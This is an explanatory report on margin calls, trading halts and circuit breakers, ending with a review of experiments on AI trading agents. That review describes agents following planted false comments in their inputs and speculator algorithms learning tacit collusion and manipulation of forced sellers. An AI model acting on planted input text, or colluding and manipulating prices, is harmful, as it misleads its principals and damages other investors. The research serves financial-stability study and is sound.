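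Murphy and Vause cite a study by O'Neill and Vause, who find that derivatives users choose to hold enough liquid assets for most margin calls but not for the most extreme ones. That is reasonable for each user, who does not bear the cost that its forced sales impose on others. A margin buffer forces users to set more aside in advance. A minimum cash requirement for non-banks would do the same and could also cover variation margin. Regulation Tomorrow's *BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO publish three final reports on margin* describes better preparation by non-banks as one aim of the international reforms, but supervisors have much less power over many hedge funds and commodity firms than over banks.

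Central banks can supply cash without anyone having to hold it in advance, as the Bank of England now offers to do for large insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds. This is the cheapest reserve in calm times and the only one large enough for a crisis like March 2020. It works best for firms with good collateral and a temporary need for cash. A hydroelectric producer has future electricity to sell but few government bonds to pledge, so it would still need help from a bank or its government. Firms that expect such loans also have a reason to hold less cash of their own, so central bank lending and minimum reserves work better together.

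## Trading halts and price limits

Margin rules determine how much investors have to sell after a price fall. A trading halt stops trading for a while without changing that amount, in the hope that more buyers will be ready when trading resumes. A halt can cover a whole national market or a single share, and similar controls can cut off one trading firm.

### The main designs

In the United States, all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20%. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m.

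Exchanges have changed these thresholds several times since the crash of 1987. Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator FINRA produced at the SEC's request, gives the history:

| Approved | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points on the Dow (then 12% or 19%) | 1 or 2 hours |
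| 1997 | 350 or 550 points (then about 5.4% or 8.5%) | 30 or 60 minutes |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% on the Dow | up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, or rest of day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, or rest of day |

When a trading halt is triggered by a fall of a fixed number of points, the percentage fall needed to trigger it shrinks as the market rises. By 27 October 1997, when the rule first stopped trading, its 350-point threshold was a fall of 4.5%, and the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then raised the thresholds, but the lowest was too high to stop trading in the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. The present thresholds are a compromise between halting trading on moderate falls and failing to halt it in a crash.

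The 2010 crash also led to price bands for individual shares, known as limit-up limit-down. Shares in large companies and some funds may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, and the limit for most other shares is 10%, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes, according to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* A large company's share with an average price of $40 can trade only between $38 and $42, which prevents one-penny trades like those in 2010.

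American share index futures have daily price limits that widen from 7% to 13% and then 20%, according to the law firm Sidley's guide *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). Futures exchanges also use velocity pauses, which are triggered by how fast the price moves rather than how far it is from the previous day's close. The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 was an early example.

European exchanges mostly use volatility auctions. When the next trade would be too far from a reference price, the exchange stops continuous trading for a few minutes, collects orders, and matches as many as it can at a single price. A price collar is milder, since it rejects trades outside a range and lets the rest continue.

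A kill switch cancels a single firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. This is useful when a faulty algorithm is trading, but the firm keeps any position it has already built up.

### Why a halt might help

The economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein made an influential case for halts in 1991. When prices are falling fast, buyers cannot know what price their orders will get, because the market may move a long way before the orders arrive. Cautious buyers stay away even if they think shares are cheap, which makes prices even less predictable. During a halt, the exchange can show how many shares are for sale, and buyers can bid in an auction with a better idea of what they will pay.

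A halt gives brokers time to collect margin from clients. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms argued that without planned halts, markets may stop in a disorderly way, as they had in 1987.

Halts do not always prevent crashes. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence against halts, because these countries differed from others in many ways.

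### Why a halt might hasten the fall

Traders who expect a halt may sell before it starts. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that bringing trades forward this way can make price moves larger. If a halt would close both a main market and a smaller one, some traders switch to the smaller market beforehand, and volatility rises there.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a halt. Investors in the model dislike halts because they cannot adjust their holdings when news arrives during a halt. They want to own fewer shares when trading stops, so the price has to fall until others are willing to hold the rest.

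For example, a fund might hold shares worth 100, bought partly with borrowed money, and be willing to lose at most 5 while it cannot trade. If it thinks prices could fall by 3% during a 15-minute halt, it could lose 3, so it can keep all its shares. If trading is about to stop until the next day and prices could fall by 10%, it can hold only 50 and must sell the rest before the halt, even though no lender has asked it to. As the market nears the threshold, more funds make this calculation, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

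Both arguments can be expressed as changes in the loop gain. If a halt brings in buyers and lowers the price-impact multiplier from 5 to 4, the gain in the original example drops from 0.45 to 0.36, and the total fall after a 1% shock shrinks from 1.8% to about 1.6%. A rush to sell raises the gain because funds still within their leverage limits also sell, which has the same effect as if leveraged funds at their limits owned more of the market.

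To test the model, Chen and colleagues measured how far E-mini futures were from the next market-wide threshold at each moment from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an MIT article on the research, that volatility, trading volume and the tendency towards sharp falls all increased as the distance shrank, and that volatility rose faster close to the threshold.

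The magnet effect predicts this, but margin calls and bad news also make markets more volatile as they fall. The S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days in those years, all in March 2020. The evidence closest to the threshold therefore comes largely from one fortnight when there were other good reasons for volatility.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by 5%, trading in shares, index futures and options would stop for 15 minutes. A move of 7% would end trading for the day.

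The index fell 5% on the first day. After the 15-minute halt, the loss reached 7% in seven minutes, and volume rose to its highest of the day, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). The market closed at 1:33 p.m. On Thursday, trading lasted 14 minutes, not counting the 15-minute halt, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening. By then, shares had lost 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

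China's thresholds were very close together. After a 5% fall, a further drop of 2.1% was enough to close the market until the next day, whereas an American market that has fallen 7% must lose another 6.5% to reach the second 15-minute halt. The American exchanges had a similar problem in October 1997, 18 years before China chose almost the same levels. Their first halt came at 4.5%, and within 24 minutes of reopening the market was down 7% and closed for the day. The exchanges concluded that the thresholds were too low, and that having them so close together might have added to the selling.

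The Chinese regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). That seems fair. Poor economic data came out on the first day, so prices would probably have fallen even without the circuit breaker, but the speed of the selling after the market reopened is hard to explain by news alone. Wang, Kim and colleagues also conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (2025) that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

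China already had daily price limits for single shares, and a few shares reached their upper limits even during the collapse. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of those limits grew sixfold on one measure as the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

Limits on single shares had seemed harmless before that. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined all ordinary domestic shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011 and found that trading tended to calm down before a share reached its limit, especially when its price was falling. The difference may arise because an investor who cannot sell one share can usually raise cash by selling another. A market-wide halt removes that option, which gives the investor more reason to sell before the halt begins.

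Chen advises setting thresholds according to a market's normal volatility. By that standard, China should have set a wider limit than the United States, but it set a narrower one.

### More than a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower, and SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. The market-wide halt at 7% did not trigger, because the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%.

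The error arose because the index used Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares had not yet opened, according to the SEC staff summary reposted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The New York Stock Exchange opens its shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies.

Single-share halts were triggered 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products. Arbitrage normally keeps such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, market makers often could not trade either the fund or the shares, or could not be sure of the price of one of them. In the first minutes of trading, orders to buy and sell exchange-traded products near the current price were more than 90% below their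 usual level.

The effect is clearest in three funds that track the S&P 500. SPY and a Vanguard fund had no disruptive halts, and their prices stayed close to the futures price, although the gap between their buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. The third fund, iShares' IVV, stopped trading twice. Between the two halts, its gap was more than 250 times the average, and its price moved far from the futures price. These figures come from the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), which covers 462 funds with listed options, including one that stopped trading 11 times.

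When a fund stopped trading, its options did too. After the fund reopened, dealers were slower to offer firm prices for its options than for options on other funds.

The halts may not have caused all of this, since funds whose prices were already moving strangely were more likely to be halted. Funds with little trading were the most vulnerable. Among the least traded, 23% had at least one halt, compared with 2% of those that traded more than five million shares a day. About 80% of all exchange-traded products had no halt. Still, it is hard to see how halting trading in a fund for five minutes helps when the shares it holds keep trading and its price has to catch up afterwards.

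Some exchanges now extend a halt if the reopening auction would produce a price too far from the reference price, so that more orders can arrive. In March 2020, trading in funds on exchanges with this procedure was less likely to halt again within half an hour.

### The four American halts of March 2020

The 7% threshold stopped the American market four times in ten days as the pandemic spread:

| Date in 2020 | Halt began (Eastern time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
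|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped on time. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and second-to-second price swings soon shrank. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as a normal opening auction in January, so buyers and sellers were still taking part.

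The smaller price swings are weaker evidence than they seem, because three of the halts fell within the first 20 minutes of the trading day, when prices are usually most volatile and orders are fewest. Trading would probably have become calmer by 9:50 even without a halt.

The group also found no evidence of a magnet effect. It pointed out that the index fell 6.1% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and 12.2% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. But two near misses are weak evidence of how traders behaved. On the three mornings with early halts, most of the fall had happened overnight, so traders had little time to rush to sell before the halt. Only 18 March is a proper test, because the market fell gradually from about 10:45 a.m. until the halt shortly before 1 p.m.

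The World Federation of Exchanges examined individual trades and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. This is more direct evidence against a rush to sell, though it comes from the exchanges' own trade body. Chen agrees that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the threshold, but concludes that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

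*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) reports that research elsewhere is also divided. The cases suggest that the length of the halt and the distance between thresholds matter a lot. In March 2020, American investors faced a 15-minute halt, and prices had a long way to fall before the next one. Investors in China risked being locked in until the next day. The American threshold that would also lock investors in until the next day, a 20% fall, has never been triggered, and the working group drew no conclusion about it.

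Some researchers would replace the fixed price threshold. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility has milder side effects than one triggered by price. Chen proposes that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading. Such rules could avoid halts when the market is only reacting to terrible news, but a price threshold is simple, and firms can prepare for it.

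### What keeps running during a halt

A market-wide halt does not reduce anyone's debts. A leveraged fund that has to sell assets worth 9 to get back to its limit still has to sell them when trading resumes, unless it finds cash in the meantime. A trader can check prices and place a bid during a fifteen-minute halt, but that is rarely enough time for a pension fund's trustees to approve a transfer or for a company to arrange a loan. The first halt of March 2020 came on the same day as that month's largest variation margin calls.

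A longer halt gives firms more time but leaves lenders and clearing houses without the current price they need to value collateral. The last traded price becomes less reliable by the hour. The London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading in 2022, but this did not solve the problem, and the exchange also cancelled the day's trades. A fund that cannot sell the halted asset may sell something else to meet its margin calls, which spreads the fall to markets that were calm.

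Markets coordinate their halts better than they did in 1987, but still imperfectly. In March 2020 the Chicago exchange heard of each halt in share trading on a conference call and then stopped its share index futures by hand, a process that took about a minute. About 4,400 contracts traded during these delays, and options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades. Since October 2020, futures have reopened five minutes before shares to give share traders a price to work from.

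A trading halt can leave hedgers worse off. Suppose a bank has sold put options and hedges them by selling futures. Its model requires it to have sold 50 units of futures when the market is down 7% and 70 when it is down 11%. If trading stops at 7% and reopens at 11%, the bank cannot sell the other 20 on the way down. It loses money on the unhedged part of its options and then has to sell all 20 at once, probably alongside other banks with similar options. A kill switch can harm a single firm in the same way if it blocks trades that would have closed a risky position.

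### New European rules and longer trading hours

The European Union revised its rules after the energy crisis of 2022. Under the law published in March 2024, trading venues must be able to halt or limit trading in an emergency as well as after a large price move. They must also publish the principles behind their circuit breakers, and national authorities can intervene if a venue fails to act.

*Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) sets out the details in a draft standard, which ESMA sent to the European Commission in April 2025. The draft sets no common percentages. Each venue would choose between halts and price collars, and would normally need two reference prices. A static price stays fixed for a period and detects a slow slide, while a dynamic price follows recent trades and detects a sudden jump. Venues would have to review their settings at least once a year,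 considering each product's volatility and liquidity and how often the mechanism has triggered. The older standard applies until the new one takes effect.

ESMA had wanted venues to publish each year how often their circuit breakers triggered. Several respondents objected that too much detail could mislead investors or help manipulators, and ESMA now proposes that venues give this information only to regulators. Venues would still publish the range of their price collars. Publishing the range lets firms prepare, but traders who know exactly where trading will stop can try to sell just before that point.

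European venues can set different limits for each product, but the same share may trade on several venues with different limits. A halt on one venue could then move the selling to another, much as arbitrage and forced sales moved between New York and Chicago in 1987.

Longer trading hours create a similar gap. American exchanges have been seeking to trade shares almost around the clock, but the single-share price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., according to the SEC's page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. The market-wide thresholds also take effect only at 9:30. Futures already trade through most of the night under their own price limit, which was 5% in March 2020. E-mini futures hit that limit before the stock market opened on three of the four days with halts that month. The price could not go lower, so traders who wanted to sell had to wait. On 16 March, the S&P 500 then fell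 past the 7% threshold for a market-wide halt one second after the opening.

The futures exchange has since widened the overnight limit to 7% and added a 3.5% limit that moves with recent prices. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, from the large trading firm Optiver, proposes going further, with overnight halts that end in a reopening and apply to shares and futures together. The case for such halts gets stronger as more trading moves to the night, when fewer buyers are awake and the same forced sale moves the price further. Round-the-clock trading also makes closing "for the rest of the day" less effective, because investors can turn to another market that is still open, as they could to Hyperliquid when the Seoul exchange halted in July 2026.

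### Slowing trades without stopping them

Exchanges can also slow trading all the time instead of halting it in an emergency. In a frequent batch auction, which Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and matches them at one price. Being a millionth of a second faster than a competitor then hardly matters, so market makers face less risk that faster traders will trade against their outdated prices before they can update them, and can offer to trade larger amounts.

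A speed bump delays orders by a fixed time. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update certain prices before a fast trader can exploit the old ones.

Both methods could make a flash crash less likely by keeping more buy orders in the market, and neither has a threshold for traders to rush towards. But they work over microseconds to seconds, so they do little for a fund that needs until the next morning to find cash. A batch auction long enough to help that fund would have to last hours and would have most of the drawbacks of a halt.

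## Experiments on whether AI agents sell together

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as trades, without a person approving each one. Few agents trade real money yet, so most evidence on how they would behave in a falling market comes from experiments.

### How much autonomy agents have in finance

The most detailed figures are British. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered its detailed questions about agents:

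| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain actions (conditional autonomy) | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement (broad autonomy) | 2% |

The last line amounts to about two firms. At most 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or expected to within the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). About 21% of financial firms worldwide have moved beyond the pilot stage with agents, according to a survey described in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, but that figure covers every kind of task.

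These low figures seem to conflict with a estimate in another paper. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share trading in the largest markets. The sources probably use different definitions. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the wholesale markets standards body FMSB, says that trading firms mostly use AI as a component of conventional software. For example, a model may forecast trading volume for an algorithm that then splits up and places orders by fixed rules. FMSB's members were not aware of anyone using generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to trade directly.

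FMSB also points out that price collars and limits on order size, positions or losses work independently of the AI. Its evidence comes from discussions with its own members, who have an interest in showing that existing controls are good enough. The controls do limit the damage from a faulty model. But a loss limit can also force a sale, however carefully the AI chose the position.

AI that only advises investors is much more common than AI that trades for them. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a paper on language models in asset markets, cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. Among AI users, 37% had used it for investment research and recommendations. Needing a person to approve each sale mainly slows the selling. If thousands of clients ask the same model about the same price fall and get the same answer, many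 may still sell at the same time.

In its November 2026 assessment, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered the danger of many agents responding to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that month that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

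### Investors that learned to run on a sound fund

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI in a game about a mutual fund. Each AI investor decides whether to redeem its shares or stay. If the fund's underlying finances are weak enough, it fails whatever the investors do. If they are strong enough, it survives even if everyone redeems. In between, each investor does best by doing what the others do.

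Some of the investors used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and updates it after every try. These investors all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive a full run. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too.

Suppose staying in the fund pays 1.2 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of 1.08, while redeeming always pays 1. The algorithm has correctly estimated the value of staying at 1.08, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the fund fails once, the estimate falls to 0.97, so the algorithm starts to redeem. Redeeming gives it no new information about staying, so the mistake can last.

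These investors reached the worst joint outcome through their own training, without any lender or risk limit forcing them out. *Ex Machina* (2026), the full paper on the experiment, links the excess redemptions to the risk that the fund defaults. A firm could catch this particular fault before using its algorithm by checking how the algorithm treats a sound fund. This check would be harder in a market whose prices already reflect what other firms' algorithms have learned.

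The other investors were language models, which do not learn from repeated payoffs in the game. They never redeemed when the fund was strong. When the fund's strength was in the middle range, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some redeemed and some stayed. Anand and colleagues inferred these predictions from the models' written reasoning, which is useful evidence but may not fully reveal why a model redeemed or stayed.

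When each language model also received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the fund's finances, the models' predictions converged and they took the same action. The Q-learning investors did not respond to the signals. Anand and colleagues present the signals as a possible remedy for the language models' unpredictability. But in the theory behind this test, investors with such signals stay in the fund when its finances are above some level and leave when they are below it. A small piece of bad news near that level could then make nearly all the models withdraw at once, whereas models that disagree leave at least part of the money in the fund.

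### Language models that ignored the crowd

People often sell because they see others selling. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models do the same by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Before deciding what to do, each participant sees the trading history and receives a private signal about whether an asset's value is high or low. The signal is informative but can be wrong.

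Hansen and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve system, averaged the results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 Instruct 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They called a decision rational if it followed the private signal.

| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Rational decisions | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in an information cascade, which ignore the private signal because of others' trades | 0–9% | about 20% |

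The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. When the models did ignore their signal, they traded against the trend, which in a falling market would mean buying from people who have to sell.

Other people's trades can contain useful information, so ignoring them is sometimes a mistake. Hansen and Lee found that the models relied too heavily on their own signals, which sometimes reduced their profit. When given guidance on how to maximise profit, the models followed others in some cases when doing so was profitable, though they remained reluctant. Hansen and Lee chose this guidance to imitate the tuning that a financial firm would probably do, so models in commercial use may follow others more than the untuned models did.

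The colours of the signals also affected the models' answers. The models did well when green meant a probable high value and red a probable low one, but they gave very few rational answers after Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. A human trader might make this mistake too, but thousands of agents running on one model could all make it on the same day.

This experiment tests only imitation. Investors who independently reach the same conclusion can sell just as heavily. Each participant had its own signal, while in a real crash most agents would see the same prices and headlines. Hansen and Lee leave the risk from firms using similar models to other research.

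Laboratory markets have also produced reassuring results, but with a similar gap. Hansen and Lee cite Henning and colleagues (2025), who let language models choose how much cash to invest in a risky asset. The models priced it near its fundamental value, the value justified by its future payments. They could calculate this value because they had the expected dividends and the interest rate. Nobody had such information about Treasuries in March 2020 or bitcoin in October 2025. In other simulated auctions, language models have extrapolated recent prices and produced bubbles much like those of human traders. The wording of the instructions affected the size of the bubbles.

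Hansen and Lee also cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' price expectations varied less than people's. This smaller variation may matter more for market stability than the accuracy of each expectation, because the buyers in a crash are people who disagree with the sellers.

### More capable models made more similar errors

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this similarity directly. They divide each agent's trades into a corrective part, which pushes the price towards the asset's value, and everything else. If the rest is unrelated across agents, one agent's mistaken sale offsets another's mistaken purchase. If it is correlated, part of it remains however many agents there are. For N agents, the variance of their average error is

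(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

where σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. The first term shrinks as agents join the market, but the second does not.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. A single model's errors had a variance of 0.021. Averaging errors across a very large group could not reduce the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models' errors. The average error of ten such agents would have a variance of 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their errors were independent. Adding ninety more agents would reduce it only to 0.010.

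Pairs of more capable models made more similar errors. Depending on the measure of general ability, the regressions explained 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, so a regulator could not rely on a mix of suppliers to make agents trade differently. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would, especially about the effect of a shared supplier.

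Similar behaviour made prices more accurate when the agents had good information. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues mixed language models with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the value more closely. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that traded more aggressively on a mispricing corrected it better.

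Ross and colleagues then had all agents read eight false comments in every round, which said that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. The price error now grew with the number of language models and reached five to seven times its baseline, making the market less stable than one with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the asset's value under ordinary mixed commentary, but with the false comments only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

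Every comment told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily models follow instructions in their input. The simulation also had no human traders for comparison, and people who read the same warning everywhere might have sold too. The study does not establish that more capable models make a market riskier, because the link between capability and similarity comes from one experiment and the damage from false information comes from another, which tested only three models.

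Even so, a forced sale could produce a weaker version of these conditions without anybody spreading lies. When a price falls, commentators tend to look for bad news that would explain it. If many agents read those explanations and lower their estimates of the asset's value, they will behave like the investors in Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash, who saw a falling price and suspected that other traders had bad news.

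### Speculators that learn to exploit predictable sellers

Agents can also worsen a fall in prices by correctly predicting what others will do. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which reinforcement-learning algorithms replace well-informed speculators. The algorithms earned more than they would have under competition, without agreeing, communicating or intending to collude. Sometimes this happened because they learned strategies that respond to price signals. In markets with a lot of random trading, it happened because a flaw in their learning led them to discard aggressive strategies too early.

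In their later work, the algorithms can plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) explains how informed AI speculators could manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In the model from *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a few speculators trade aggressively in the same direction to create a bubble or push the price too low, then unwind their positions together at a profit. Goldstein (2026) told an ECB conference that the algorithms learn to coordinate on such price paths, which end in crash-like reversals and make prices more volatile.

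Margin models and risk limits turn their users into positive-feedback investors. The market in the first example was worth 10,000 for every 100 that leveraged funds held, and selling 1% of it lowered prices by 5%. Suppose speculators sell shares worth 20 in that market. The price falls by 1%, and the funds' forced sales extend the fall to 1.8%. The speculators then buy their 20 back, which raises the price to 0.8% below its starting level. On average, they sold at 0.5% below the starting price and bought at 1.3% below it, so they earn 0.8% of 20, or 0.16. If no fund had been forced to sell, the speculators would have bought and sold at the same average price and earned nothing.

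People have long used this method. In October 1987, for example, traders sold ahead of the portfolio insurers. A planning algorithm would not need any information about the insurers, since it could learn from repeated trading that pushing prices down tends to bring more selling.

To exploit a margin rule reliably, a speculator needs to know roughly what the rule is and how many holders are close to their limits. This complicates the case for more transparent margin models, because a published model also helps others estimate when customers will have to sell. Publishing the rules is still reasonable where positions stay private, but it is riskier when outsiders can see the positions too, as they partly could before the nickel squeeze.

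*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) concludes that learning agents can also amplify positive-feedback traders in markets where software sets prices by a formula. The paper derives a threshold at which market makers stop trading, and a range of conditions in which those who have left do not return, though they would have kept trading had they never left. A brief attack on predictable sellers could therefore reduce the supply of buyers long after the attack ends.

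These results depend on assumptions that favour coordination. Dou and colleagues' planning model has only a few speculators and requires price-chasing investors who keep trading. Real investors might change their rules after losing money, though a fund can't easily change a margin rule that its clearing house sets. The agents in both of their studies are reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the results are weak evidence about whether a language model would discover the same strategy.

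### Would crises become rarer or sharper?

Hansen and Lee cite a more general theory from Jon Danielsson, whose work on value-at-risk limits appears earlier, and Andreas Uthemann. The two argued in 2024 that AI will probably make future crises more intense because it responds so quickly to shocks.

After a shock, an investor does better by holding or buying if the trouble passes, and by selling if others are about to sell. People may take days to decide, but a fast agent decides almost at once. If it expects the trouble to pass, it buys and helps absorb the shock. If it expects others to sell, it tries to sell first, because the earliest sellers get the best price. With fast agents, some shocks that would have grown into slow crises among hesitant people would disappear, while others would become crises within minutes or hours.

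The loop gain depends heavily on whether AI agents buy or sell when prices fall. Suppose leveraged funds alone produce a gain of 0.45, and AI agents with no debt manage another 2% of the market. If all these agents sell 5% of their shares for each 1% fall in price, they add 0.02 × 5 × 5, or 0.5, to the gain. If they all buy at the same rate, they subtract 0.5.

| What the AI agents do after a 1% fall | Loop gain | Total fall |
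|---|---|---|
| All buy | −0.05 | 0.95% |
| Half buy and half sell | 0.45 | 1.8% |
| Half sell and half do nothing | 0.70 | 3.3% |
| All sell | 0.95 | 20% |

The experiments partly support the theory. Ross and colleagues produced both outcomes with the same models, and which one occurred depended on the quality of the information the agents read, not on the size of the shock. The Q-learning investors in the fund game sold too readily, even when holding was clearly better, so fast learning agents may not make crises rarer. The language models in that game split in the middle range, where Danielsson and Uthemann's argument depends on them moving together, and they moved together only after receiving private signals.

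None of these experiments tests the effect of speed. The agents take turns or act in rounds, so a model that needs a minute to respond does as well as one that needs a millisecond. The best evidence on speed comes from real crashes involving much simpler software, such as the flash crash of 2010 and the crypto liquidations of October 2025. These crashes suggest that automated selling can compress a crisis into minutes, but they are not evidence that more intelligent agents would have prevented them.

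On balance, the "sharper" part of the prediction has more support than the "rarer" part. The main counterevidence is agents' reluctance to follow the crowd, which Hansen and Lee found in models that developers have long since replaced. If models do become more similar as they become more capable, as Ross and colleagues find, results from older models may understate how alike newer ones would be.

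### What the experiments leave out

The largest gap for anyone interested in margin spirals is that the agents in these experiments are mostly free to hold on:

| Study | AI agents | How one agent's selling affects others | Closest thing to a forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Q-learning and language models | Redemptions can make the fund fail | None |
| Hansen and Lee | Language models | Later traders see earlier trades | None |
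| Ross and colleagues | Language models | Orders move the price | None |
| *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* | Planning algorithms | Orders move the price | Investors who sell mechanically after a fall |

None of these experiments includes a lender or clearing house, so none has margin calls that rise with volatility. This could make agents look either safer or more dangerous than they are. A language model that would sensibly buy during a crash may have to sell instead if its fund has reached its leverage limit. But an agent that anticipates margin calls might keep more cash than a human manager would, and so avoid the forced sale.

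The Bank for International Settlements is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a test that comes closer to this problem. *Project Logos* (2026) is a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The project will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and observe how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. It also aims to find conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike.

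The comparison with rule-based managers is useful because the rules in use today already produce forced sales. Language models could sell together and still be an improvement on portfolio insurance or a volatility-control fund. Whether Logos can test this depends on which constraints it includes. A cap on holdings of one asset does not create a spiral unless a price fall makes the cap tighter. When BIS last updated its project description, on 4 June 2026, it listed Logos as ongoing and reported no results.

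## Proposals for limiting forced selling by AI agents

Published experiments with AI agents leave out margin calls, but researchers and officials have already proposed ways to slow selling in markets where agents trade. Useful tests of each proposal are whether it takes effect before the selling is over, whether it covers margin calls as well as trades, whether it also stops buyers, and whether agents can anticipate and exploit it.

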